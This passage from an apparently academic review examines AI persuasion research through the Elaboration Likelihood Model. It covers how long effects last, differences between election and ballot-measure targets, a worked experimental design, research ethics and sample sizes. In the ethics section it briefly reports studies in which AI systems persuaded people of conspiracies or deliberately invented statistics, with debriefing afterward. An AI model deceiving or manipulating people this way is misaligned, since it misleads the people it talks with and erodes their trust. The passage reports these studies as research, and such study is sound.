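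Without that instruction, the models appealed to logic in 68.9 percent of their turns, compared with 22.6 percent of human replies to the same Reddit posts. Models also cited evidence more often, while people relied more on negative emotions and on the experiences of ordinary people. The pattern varied by subject. In conversations about mental health, the models' most distinctive technique was encouragement, which appeared in 53.1 percent of their turns, compared with 19.6 percent overall.

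Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI systems persuade people so well and seem objective. It might, but the simulated conversations had no human reader, so the audit could not measure whether anyone changed their mind or thought about the logic. Length also complicates the comparison with Reddit. Nearly all of the models' turns contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4 percent of the human replies, but models tend to write long, structured answers, which leave more room for every kind of technique.

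Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, propose a more detailed way to score English text. Their index measures 15 dimensions by counting words and other textual features. Of these, they associate evidence, specific detail and logical connections with the central route, and signs of authority and emotional language mainly with the peripheral route. The scores could help researchers check how two messages differ. Gong and colleagues say that the scores describe language and do not show whether a claim is true or an inference valid.

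Some features in the index could work as either argument or cue. One dimension covers the number of supporting reasons in a text. The team classes this as reasoning, but notes that for less involved readers a dense set of reasons can work as a length cue. Fluency can also work either way. Words such as "because" and "therefore" make an argument easier to follow, which helps readers who want to judge it. But people also mistake ease of reading for truth, so the same clear prose can make a bad argument more convincing to someone who isn't checking it.

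A logical style is not evidence that a reader used logic. One reader can accept a paragraph full of statistics because it looks well researched, while another can think hard about a neighbor's story, asking whether the same thing would happen to her. A researcher who looked only at the text would wrongly classify the first reader's processing as central and the second's as peripheral.

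## Do effects on weakly held claims last, and do they carry over to issues people care about?

Many AI persuasion tests ask for people's opinions again within minutes of the conversation. If the ELM is right, people who weighed the arguments should keep a new opinion longer, defend it better and act on it more often than people who relied on a cue, even if both groups give the same answer right after the conversation. So if AI systems change weakly held opinions mainly through cues, the changes should fade quickly, and researchers could detect this only by asking again later.

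### Why thinking should make an opinion last

Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is about memory. A student who weighs the case for a senior exam connects the exam with things she already knows, such as how her older friends found jobs, and goes over her new opinion several times. Any of those connections can later remind her of the opinion. A student who agrees because a national commission proposed the exam has only that connection, so if he forgets who proposed it, he has no reason left to agree.

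The results of Chaiken's telephone calls fit this explanation, since her involved students kept their new opinions better over ten days than the uninvolved ones did. But she tested only one delay, with one small sample.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 54 datasets from 18 reports. Each compared a credible source with a noncredible one and measured opinions at least twice after the message. The credible source's advantage was 0.35 standard deviations at first. About two weeks later, on average, it was 0.21.

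A credible source's effect may last longer when people receive the message repeatedly. Johnson and Watkins (1971) gave some people a message once and others the same message five times. The credible source's advantage was large in both groups at first (1.62 and 1.38). Four weeks later, it was 0.39 among people who had received the message once and 1.29 among those who had received it five times. Repetition may have given people more chance to think, or it may just have helped them remember the source. The difference is also uncertain because each group had only 19 people.

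Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested memory for the source more directly. Three weeks after a message, they reminded some participants of who had delivered it. The credible source's advantage, initially 0.35, rose to 0.75 among those who were reminded and fell to 0.02 among those who weren't. The source's influence seems to have depended on people having the source in mind when they gave their opinion.

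#### The fading is fastest on new topics

Kumkale and colleagues also sorted the studies by whether people probably already had an opinion on the topic. Those where people probably had none included studies of invented products and a fictitious political issue in a foreign country, so their topics resemble some of those in AI tests.

| People who received the message | Credible source's advantage at first | Advantage later | Share remaining |
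|---|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 | 47% |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Prior opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 | 67% |

A trusted source had by far the most influence on people who had no opinion and knew little, and its influence on them also faded the most. In about a quarter of the studies, some people received the message without any information about its source. Their opinions moved back by only 0.07 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. So the message's effect lasted better than the source's, as the ELM predicts.

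But the two figures measure different things. The source's advantage is the gap between people who trusted the source and people who doubted it. That gap can close even if those who trusted the source don't change their minds back, because the doubters can forget their doubts and move toward the message. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The researchers also could not compare strong with weak arguments, because the original experimenters had rarely varied argument strength.

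The results for personal relevance fit the ELM less well. Among people with a prior opinion, a credible source had about the same advantage on topics that affected them (0.33) as on topics that did not (0.31), whereas the ELM would predict a smaller advantage on topics that affected them. Among people without a prior opinion, the advantage did not fade on relevant topics, but that finding comes from only two datasets of 40 people each, and in both the second measurement was on the same day as the first.

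### What remained after AI conversations

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after conversations with GPT-4o about UK political issues. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained, or three to four points of the original nine or so on a 100-point scale. These are averages over many issues, so they don't show whether opinions on obscure issues faded faster than opinions on familiar ones.

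In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, contacting people again after five to ten months. By then the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI systems kept about 15 percent of their effect and the humans about 5 percent, though the human figure is very rough because the remaining effect was so small. The elite debaters had picked the ten policy positions because they expected to argue them well, not because people cared little about the issues.

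Lin and colleagues measured how much of the effect lasted on a choice people had firmer opinions about, Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They contacted participants more than a month after the conversation, and 84 percent responded. People whose preference had moved ten points right after the conversation were, on average, about 3.4 points from where they had started. If everyone who did not respond had returned to their original view, the figure would be about 2.5 points.

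This method measures how much each person's view moved, whatever the cause. A more direct method compares people who talked with the pro-Harris model with people who talked with the pro-Trump model. In that comparison, 26 percent of the original effect on candidate preference remained, which was not significantly different from zero. The original difference was only 2.9 points, so what remained was less than one point, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. The team defends the first method for this reason, citing simulations in which the direct comparison often misses effects that persist.

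*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, presents the third of the effect that lasted as an answer to critics who expected such changes to be volatile and inconsequential. It is a fair answer on volatility, but whether the change is consequential also depends on its size, which is about one point (a third of the original 2.9).

The election campaign was also a rough test of resistance, because people who followed the news would have met many opposing arguments. Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence that attention to news changed how much of the effect lasted. Persistence also did not differ significantly between people who could describe something from the conversation and those who could not, though the estimate for candidate preference was in the direction of more persistence among those who remembered. Under the ELM, people can keep an opinion they formed by thinking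 about a message even if they forget the message.

#### Studies with other kinds of target

Some studies found no fading, but they did not target claims about policy or products. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system raised people's ratings of their own intellectual humility, and the increase was the same size 14 days later. The analysis included 400 people, so this is fairly solid evidence about a self-reported trait, but it is weaker evidence about whether a person persuaded that a tax is a good idea will still think so in two weeks.

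*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested moral judgments on about 50 people. Its index of persuasion was higher after conversations with a moralizing chatbot than after neutral ones, both immediately (0.087 against −0.020) and two weeks later (0.158 against 0.030). The later difference was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers, so the apparent growth over the two weeks is probably noise.

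*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) is the study closest to a test of the ELM's prediction. It compared discussing a common myth with an AI tutor to reading a textbook-style correction of the same myth. The tutor was more effective at first, but its advantage had shrunk by the follow-up two months later. Both groups still did better than a neutral control group.

The researchers offer two explanations. The tutor may have made the correction easy to follow, by using familiar terms and addressing specific confusions, without making people think more deeply about it. Alternatively, the effects of any single session may decay naturally. They note that research on conspiracy beliefs attributes the initial change to facts as well as ease of reading. The study shows that a conversation can be more effective on the first day and lose much of that advantage later, which is a reason to be careful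 with tests that stop on the first day.

### What fading can and cannot reveal

The AI effects on political opinions seem to have faded more like the influence of a trusted source than like that of a message without one. In the older studies, the opinions of people who received only a message hardly reverted over two weeks, whereas GPT-4o's effect had shrunk by about 60 percent after a month.

But this is weak evidence that the AI systems persuaded people through cues. The delays were different, and people hear about political issues from many other sources in a month. Some of the immediate change may also have been politeness toward the chatbot or the researchers, which would disappear by the follow-up whether or not people had weighed the arguments. The effects of arguments fade too, since people forget reasons as well as sources. In the 2026 study, human persuaders' effects shrank at least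 as much as the AI systems' did, so the cause of the fading probably isn't specific to AI.

Under the ELM, an opinion formed with more elaboration should fade more slowly than one formed with less, though it can still fade. To test this, a researcher would need two groups whose opinions moved by about the same amount at first, one of which had more reason or opportunity to think. The follow-ups on political issues lacked that comparison. They show that the changes shrink a good deal within months, but not what caused the original changes.

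Persistence is also hard to interpret. Kelman and Hovland restored a source's influence by reminding people of the source, and a follow-up survey may do something similar if its invitation or questions remind people of their earlier conversation with the AI system. Some cue effects would then look more durable in the survey than they are in everyday life. This is speculation, since the AI studies did not test it.

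### From a ballot measure to a presidential election

Researchers can test whether an effect carries over to issues people care about by running similar conversations on different targets. Lin and colleagues did this with candidates in three countries and with a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing and regulating psychedelic substances. In each case, people rated their support from 0 to 100.

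| Target and people | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates | Models arguing for opposite sides | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian party leaders | Models arguing for opposite sides | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential candidates | Models arguing for opposite sides | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Ballot measure, people without extreme views | Models arguing for opposite sides | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
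| Ballot measure, strong opponents | Model arguing for it against a control group | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters | Model arguing against it against a control group | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The effect on the ballot measure was about eight times the effect on the US candidates and a little over twice the effects in Canada and Poland. We would expect this if people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought less about. But the comparison is imperfect, because the 22.7-point effect on the ballot measure comes from the 193 people left after the researchers excluded everyone with extreme views, while the candidate figures include committed partisans.

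A few minutes of conversation about psychedelics can also address most of what a voter needs to decide on that issue. A preference between Harris and Trump depends on opinions about many policies, as well as character and party, so a conversation that greatly changes one of those opinions might change the overall preference only a little. The effect on candidate preference could therefore be smaller even if people listened to both conversations in the same way.

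Strong opinions on the ballot measure did not reliably protect people from persuasion. The 22.7-point gap is between two models arguing opposite sides, so each moved people by about 11 points if they were equally effective. A single model moved strong opponents by about 15 points, though there were only 99 of them, while strong supporters moved by less than 6. An extreme answer about a measure someone first heard of last week may be less firm than a moderate preference between two famous politicians.

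All three candidate experiments concerned national leaders in polarized contests, but the effects in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large as in the United States. Whether an experiment concerns a candidate or a ballot measure therefore predicts the size of its effect rather poorly.

#### When the conversation is about the voter's own priority

In Canada and Poland, people first chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the model then discussed that issue while arguing for a candidate. Even though people cared about the issue, the ordinary models moved their preferences about five points toward whichever candidate they argued for, which put the two groups about ten points apart.

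Much of this depended on the models' use of facts. When Lin and colleagues barred the models from using facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. This measure gives a clearer result than stated votes did. It suggests that information can persuade people on topics they consider important but, as with other tests of information, does not show whether people weighed the facts or were impressed by them.

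A referee of the earlier manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, was uneasy about letting people choose the topic in the American experiment, because people may hold stronger opinions on the issues they prioritize, and those issues may be tied to party loyalty. The referee suggested assigning issues at random, including ones on which people lack strong opinions. This would have let the researchers compare issues on which people do and don't hold strong opinions within one election.

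#### Debates on topics of low, medium and high opinion strength

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built that kind of comparison into the design of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 60 Americans rate a pool of debate propositions and chose 30, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They sorted these into three groups of ten by how strong people's opinions were on average.

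In the main experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. The software assigned sides at random, so many people argued against their own view. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. After the debate, people rated their agreement with the proposition again, and the team checked whether they had moved toward their opponent's side.

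GPT-4 with personal information was the most persuasive opponent. People who debated it had 81 percent higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without that information. This advantage was statistically significant on topics of low and medium opinion strength. On topics of high opinion strength, the estimated increase in odds was 64 percent and was not statistically significant.

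The results leave open whether the advantage disappears when people have strong opinions. The interval on strong-opinion topics ran from 15 percent lower odds to 216 percent higher odds, a range that includes both no advantage and one more than twice the overall figure. The team analyzed each group of topics separately, and a significant result in one group alongside a nonsignificant one in another is weak evidence of a difference, as in Chaiken's first experiment. Each combination of opponent, information and topic strength had only 50 debates.

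The comparison also concerns GPT-4's lead over a human opponent, which could stay the same while both became less persuasive. In every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4, people tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. Arguing a side in public seems to have made them believe it more. This makes the debates very different from tests in which people mostly read what a chatbot writes, and GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage.

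Salvi and colleagues measured opinion strength by topic, and describe it as reflecting how controversial or polarized a topic is and how easily people change their minds about it. So someone who has never thought about a divisive topic still counts as debating a high-strength one.

#### Differences between people

Averages for a topic hide differences between the people who discuss it. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, prior knowledge and prior agreement affected how far the AI systems outdid humans, but that doesn't show how far the AI systems moved each kind of person. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that, among people who initially disagreed with a policy position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of human persuaders. People can disagree with a position without caring much about the issue,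 and someone who moves only from 45 to 55 counts as having changed sides, but initial opposition clearly left plenty of room for persuasion.

Lin and colleagues looked for the characteristics that best predicted large effects, using 19 measures taken before the conversation in Canada and 18 in Poland. These included interest in politics and how important people thought policy was in choosing a candidate. In Canada, the best predictor was general trust in AI, with larger effects among people who trusted it more. In Poland, it was age, with smaller effects among older people. The analysis was exploratory and the results differed between the countries, but the Canadian result would make sense if people used the AI system's reputation as a cue, or gave more weight to facts from a source they considered reliable.

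### From opinions to actions

The razor experiment gave only weak support to the ELM's prediction about behavior, because it measured students' intentions to buy rather than actual purchases.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behavior, such as signing a petition. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. In a second experiment, reports of having learned something correlated with larger changes in attitude (0.85) but not with changes in behavior (−0.16). Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act.

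The ELM would predict the opposite if the information had produced carefully considered opinions, so the result is some evidence against the idea that a conversation full of facts persuades people through the central route. It isn't decisive, because signing a petition also depends on how the request is made and how much effort it takes, and because noise in 15 estimates can hide a real correlation. Still, the result means that a large change on an attitude scale is a poor guide to what people will do next.

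### When a weak target overstates influence, and when it understates it

A test on a weakly held claim may overstate a chatbot's influence because people have little reason to resist, or understate it because they don't bother to weigh good arguments. Someone with no view on rules for space exploration gives up nothing by adopting the chatbot's view. But a person with a decision to make might pay more attention to the same arguments and find them far more convincing.

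The 1981 exam experiment shows how large the second error can be. Strong arguments left students who expected to face the exam about 0.8 above the group that heard no message, but left students with little at stake only about 0.3 above it. A researcher who tested strong arguments only on students with little at stake would have measured about two-fifths of their effect on students who expected the exam. Weak arguments left students with little at stake about level with the no-message group but students facing the exam about 0.3 below it, so the same researcher would have missed this negative effect.

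In most of the cases researchers have tested, the evidence favors the view that tests on weakly held claims overstate how persuasive AI systems are. When an issue is tied to party or lasting values, a test on an unfamiliar question probably exaggerates how far an AI system can move people. AI systems moved people more on the ballot measure than on the American candidates, and in the 1989 meta-analysis, people whose values were involved resisted even strong arguments. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain, since the effects in Canada and Poland were also large.

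Immediate ratings also overstate lasting influence, on familiar political issues as well as unfamiliar ones. It is less clear whether they overstate it more for weakly held claims. Older research on credible sources suggests that they do, at least when people know little and rely on the source. The AI studies have not made that comparison, and they give no sign of a difference, since roughly a third of the effect remained for both UK political issues and US candidates. The mismatch between attitudes and petition signing suggests that ratings overstate effects on behavior too, although this mismatch doesn't depend on the claim being weakly held.

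Tests on weakly held claims most plausibly understate persuasion for decisions that affect people personally and on which they have no settled view, such as a choice between two treatments or two pensions. A patient choosing between treatments has good reason to listen and few opinions to defend. If the AI system's arguments are good, or look good to someone who can't check them, she may be persuaded more than a volunteer comparing two invented supplements. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from experiments on students and exams, and the effect was much weaker outside the Ohio State group.

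## How could an AI persuasion test tell the two kinds of influence apart?

A researcher could repeat the 1981 exam experiment with AI-written messages. She would have to independently vary whether the claim affects the participant, how good the arguments are, and who they seem to come from. The example below uses made-up numbers.

### One design, worked through

Suppose the participants earn money by answering surveys on an online platform. They read a false report that the platform may change how it offers paid studies. Studies now appear throughout the day, and under the plan each person would get a single batch every morning. Half the participants read that the change would reach their own accounts next month, and the other half read that it would apply only to new accounts in a country where they don't live. The plan should matter to people who take surveys for money, somewhat as the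 exam mattered to Missouri students.

An AI system writes two versions of the case for the plan, each with six arguments and about 300 words. The strong version includes the argument that members in a trial earned 9 percent more per hour because they no longer had to keep refreshing the page. The weak version includes the arguments that the list of studies would look tidier and that a manager's brother likes to get his email early. The researcher picks the arguments from a larger pool using the usual pretest.

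The weak arguments need flaws that anyone can see. Wood and colleagues found that argument quality swayed people who could draw on their own knowledge of the topic, and nobody has prior knowledge of an invented plan. If the flaw were hidden in the evidence, as it was in the Nijmegen experiment, most people would probably miss it.

Finally, a line above the text attributes it either to university specialists in online work or to a first-year student, while the text itself stays the same. That makes eight groups, and everyone rates the plan from 0 to 100. People who read a neutral description of the plan and no arguments rate it 45 on average.

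Most tests on weakly held claims resemble the half of this design in which the plan doesn't affect the participant. The table gives the average ratings in that half under three accounts of what persuades people.

| Arguments | Stated source | Argument-driven | Cue-driven | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Specialists | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Strong | Student | 59 | 46 | 54 |
| Weak | Specialists | 43 | 56 | 52 |
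| Weak | Student | 43 | 46 | 46 |

If people weigh the arguments, strong ones beat weak ones by 16 points and the source makes no difference. If they go by the source, the specialists beat the student by 10 points and argument quality makes no difference. In the mixed case, strong arguments beat weak ones by 8 points and the specialists beat the student by 6.

A test that used only good arguments from a respected source would produce only the results in the top row. Support would rise by 14, 11 or 15 points over the no-message group, and nobody could tell from these figures which account was right.

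All four groups could instead score about 55. Neither the arguments nor the stated source would then explain the change, and the researcher would have to look for another cause, such as fluent prose in all four texts or participants' politeness toward whoever ran the study.

The other half of the design shows whether a personal stake changes the balance. Suppose the mixed pattern holds for people without a stake. The ELM then predicts something like this:

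| Arguments | Stated source | Plan doesn't affect participant | Plan affects participant next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Specialists | 60 | 64 |
| Strong | Student | 54 | 62 |
| Weak | Specialists | 52 | 40 |
| Weak | Student | 46 | 38 |
| **Strong minus weak** | | **8** | **24** |
| **Specialists minus student** | | **6** | **2** |

With results like these, a test on the unaffected half would be a poor guide to how well the same AI system would persuade people who had a decision to make. But the argument gap might be as wide among people with no stake as among people with one, which could happen if a chat with an AI system makes people think whether or not they care. In that case, tests on weakly held claims would measure how people weigh arguments.

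### Low harm without low involvement

The morning batch plan is safe to test because it doesn't exist. Believing in it for ten minutes does little harm, even to people who think it will apply to them. Akbulut and colleagues could have raised involvement in their finance task just by announcing the bonus before the chat.

A personal stake makes the deception worse, though, because the half of participants told that the plan will affect them are misled about their own lives as well as about the plan. Some may worry about their income for a few minutes, and the platform would have to agree to a false story about itself.

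The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the likely value of the study justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers must explain the deception as early as feasible and let people withdraw their data. US federal rules exempt some low-risk behavioral studies from full ethics review, but a study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to being misled or kept unaware. Experimental economists avoid deception altogether because, according to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), deceived participants lose trust in experimenters and may behave differently in later studies.

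AI researchers have handled this in several ways. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) read in the consent form that the researchers would hold back some details until the end "to keep the study results valid". Those in *Tailored Truths* agreed to a warning that language models sometimes make things up, and learned afterwards that some models had invented statistics on purpose. The most thorough correction was in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), where the AI system had another conversation with everyone it had deceived and corrected every false claim. For the morning batch, a sentence saying that no such plan exists would probably be enough.

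The wording of the consent form can change the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 UK policy issues. This consistency is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers favored issues on which AI systems had been persuasive before and their method pulls the estimates for single issues toward the average. The result is still a good reason to give every group the same form and, if the ethics board agrees, to leave the persuasive purpose out of it.

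Disbelief in the cover story is harder to deal with. The Missouri students only half believed in next year's exam, and people who take surveys for a living have probably seen more cover stories than those students had. It is better to keep everyone and report how many doubted the story, because dropping the doubters would probably remove more people from the group told they would be affected than from the other group, and the two would no longer be comparable.

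One way to avoid the cover story is to pay people for choosing well. For an experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the researchers told each participant what to value, such as the safety of language models over the speed of their development, and paid a $1 bonus to anyone who picked the lettered proposal that best served those values. The proposals were invented, but the bonus gave participants a small, real stake in the choice. However, the researchers excluded 182 of 413 conversations because the participant's starting choice didn't fit the assigned values. Playing a part is also different from forming an opinion, so this method is better for studying how well people use information than what they come to believe.

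### Supporting measures and their weaknesses

**Asking about relevance.** The 1981 check measured only how likely students thought the exam was. In the razor experiment, Petty and colleagues asked which free gift students were expecting. Of the involved students, 92.5 percent correctly named a razor, and 78 percent of the others correctly named toothpaste. So most had read the instructions, but someone can remember a razor without caring about it. Better questions would be "How much would this plan affect you?" and "How much does it matter to you whether it goes ahead?" If the researcher asks them after the message, a strong case may already have made the plan seem more important. If she asks before it, she reveals what she is interested in. She could ask a separate group that reads only the cover story, but she would then have no relevance scores for the people in the main experiment.

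**Listing thoughts.** Right after the message, participants write down the thoughts they had while reading. Coders who don't know which group each participant was in mark each thought as favorable or unfavorable, and as about the arguments or the source. If a stake makes people think, their thoughts should follow the quality of the arguments more closely. But people may list reasons they came up with after making up their minds, and being asked to list thoughts can itself prompt thinking. The method also yields little if the request comes late, as it did in the razor experiment. Rating scales for argument strength are easier to fill in online, but they measure how strong people found the arguments, not how much they thought about them.

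A new study should randomly assign some people to a **no-message group** in each half of the design, because people may dislike a change to their own accounts before they have heard any argument. However, a group that reads nothing doesn't control for the effect of having a conversation. *DeliberationBench* treated a control condition as especially important because six of its twelve topics concerned chatbots and people, and chatting with one might itself shift opinions on those topics. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a quarter of the participants talked with the AI system about something irrelevant and another quarter read static information. This separates the effect of chatting from the effect of content, but it requires more groups. The neutral description that every group needs may also persuade people a little.

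If the strong and weak versions of a message each have six arguments and 300 words, length can't explain a difference in how much they persuade. Counting words is the right check because asking people how long a message felt measures only their impression. But strong arguments tend to contain more numbers, which can impress people who haven't thought about them. Equal length also removes any effect of how much AI systems write. To study that effect, the researcher would have to add groups that read more arguments.

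**Several topics and messages.** A single pair of messages may differ in some accidental way, such as an unfunny joke in one of them. With a dozen plans and several messages for each, the researcher can treat the messages as a sample and test whether the result would hold for others. But each plan needs its own pretest, and a plan about study invitations will never matter exactly as much as a plan about payment dates. People who read several invented plans are also more likely to suspect that all the plans are invented.

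Asking participants again after a month would test whether opinions formed by weighing arguments last longer than other opinions. If the claim is about an invented plan, the researcher must either leave participants deceived for that month or give up the follow-up, because people who have been told the plan doesn't exist have no opinion on it left to measure. The researcher must also send the explanation to everyone, so that people who drop out learn the truth. A delay of a few days may be the best compromise, though it would show less about which opinions last.

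### How many people would it take?

The prediction that a stake widens the argument gap concerns a single number, the difference between two gaps, so it is an interaction with one degree of freedom. An 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold requires about 7.85 divided by f² people. The 7.85 comes from squaring the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, where 1.96 is the cutoff for significance in standard errors and 0.84 is the margin needed to clear that cutoff four times out of five.

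The table applies the formula to the estimate and interval from the nine-site replication. Those figures are for need for cognition, and nobody has a comparably large estimate for involvement. The middle column converts f² to points, assuming equal groups and a standard deviation of 25 on the 100-point opinion scale.

| f² | How much wider the argument gap gets | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.056 (upper limit) | 24 points | 140 |
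| 0.025 (estimate) | 16 points | 314 |
| 0.006 (lower limit) | 8 points | about 1,310 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. In the illustration, the gap widens from 8 points to 24, so 314 people would be about enough.

The involvement studies in Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis imply a much wider range of sample sizes. By the same calculation, a test would need roughly 390 people to detect the average effect across all their outcome-relevant studies, about 100 for the Ohio State average, and about 7,400 for the average from other researchers. A researcher who doesn't know which group's results to expect should plan for far more than 314 people.

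The source's effect is harder to test. In the illustration, it falls from 6 points to 2, and detecting that change would take about 4,900 people. A stronger cue would require fewer people, but the results would apply less well to the mild cues in ordinary AI conversations.

Concluding that people didn't weigh the arguments also takes a large sample. With 314 people, the 8-point argument gap in the unaffected half would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from near zero to about 16 points. With 1,310 people, the margin would be about 4 points. Many persuasion studies improve precision by asking for opinions both before and after the message, but this helps less when people have only just heard of the plan.

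### What AI studies have already built

Several recent studies contain parts of the design. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a flood-barrier system for a fictional city so that their 407 participants would have no earlier opinions about it. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the recommendation. It used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, varying only in its warmth and in whether it explained things in terms of the participant's work or hobbies. The version with neither feature was the most persuasive. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, but the two combined did not.

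Because the arguments never changed, these differences must come from presentation. But in every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The experiment had no weak set of arguments for comparison, so it can't show whether the reasons changed their minds. The tailoring also didn't give anyone a personal stake, since a plumber who hears about flood barriers in plumbing terms still doesn't live in the city.

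*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) compared good reasoning with bad. Its 505 participants each judged 32 news comments, half of them containing a logical fallacy, under one of five statements about who had written them. Sound comments got similar ratings for logic whatever the label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 when people thought a human had written them, but 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. People who read "written by human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner. People seem to have scrutinized comments less when they trusted the source. Because the study used known fallacies, it avoided the circular approach of defining weak arguments by people's reactions. But it measured judgments of logic by people who had just read an introduction to fallacies, and they may still have agreed with comments they rated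 as illogical.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested the influence of the source alone by removing the arguments for some participants. Its 420 participants answered reasoning questions, and an AI system then contradicted an answer that each had given correctly and with about 95 percent confidence. Some had a conversation with the system, while others saw only a line stating that the other answer was correct. The line changed 17 percent of answers and the conversation changed 42 percent. The figures were 25 and 67 percent when people had learned from feedback that the system's previous four answers were right, and 6 and 21 percent when they had learned that all four were wrong. The AI system's word and its record both had some influence, but most of the effect required a conversation. The conversation's added effect may be due to the system's reasons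 or to the impression that it had plenty of them, since the researchers did not vary argument quality.

Studies that vary only how the source is labeled have produced conflicting results. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that Esther Boissin and her colleagues found no difference between conversations framed as coming from an AI system and from a human expert. Boissin concluded that people respond to the content. In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a chatbot's effect was about 13 points when it was labeled as human and about 6 points smaller when it was labeled as AI. Even a clear finding of no difference would rule out only the label as a cue.

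A 2016 experiment on people by Mullinix comes closer to including a stake. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants read about a tax cut or an education bill that either would or would not affect them directly, along with party endorsements, which can act as cues. Importance and endorsements both influenced their support. The experiment studied party loyalty and had no AI persuader, but it shows that researchers can vary personal stakes on policies outside the university. Researchers could adapt Yazan and colleagues' flood barrier by telling half the participants that the project is for their own region and giving half of each group a deliberately weak case against the experts.
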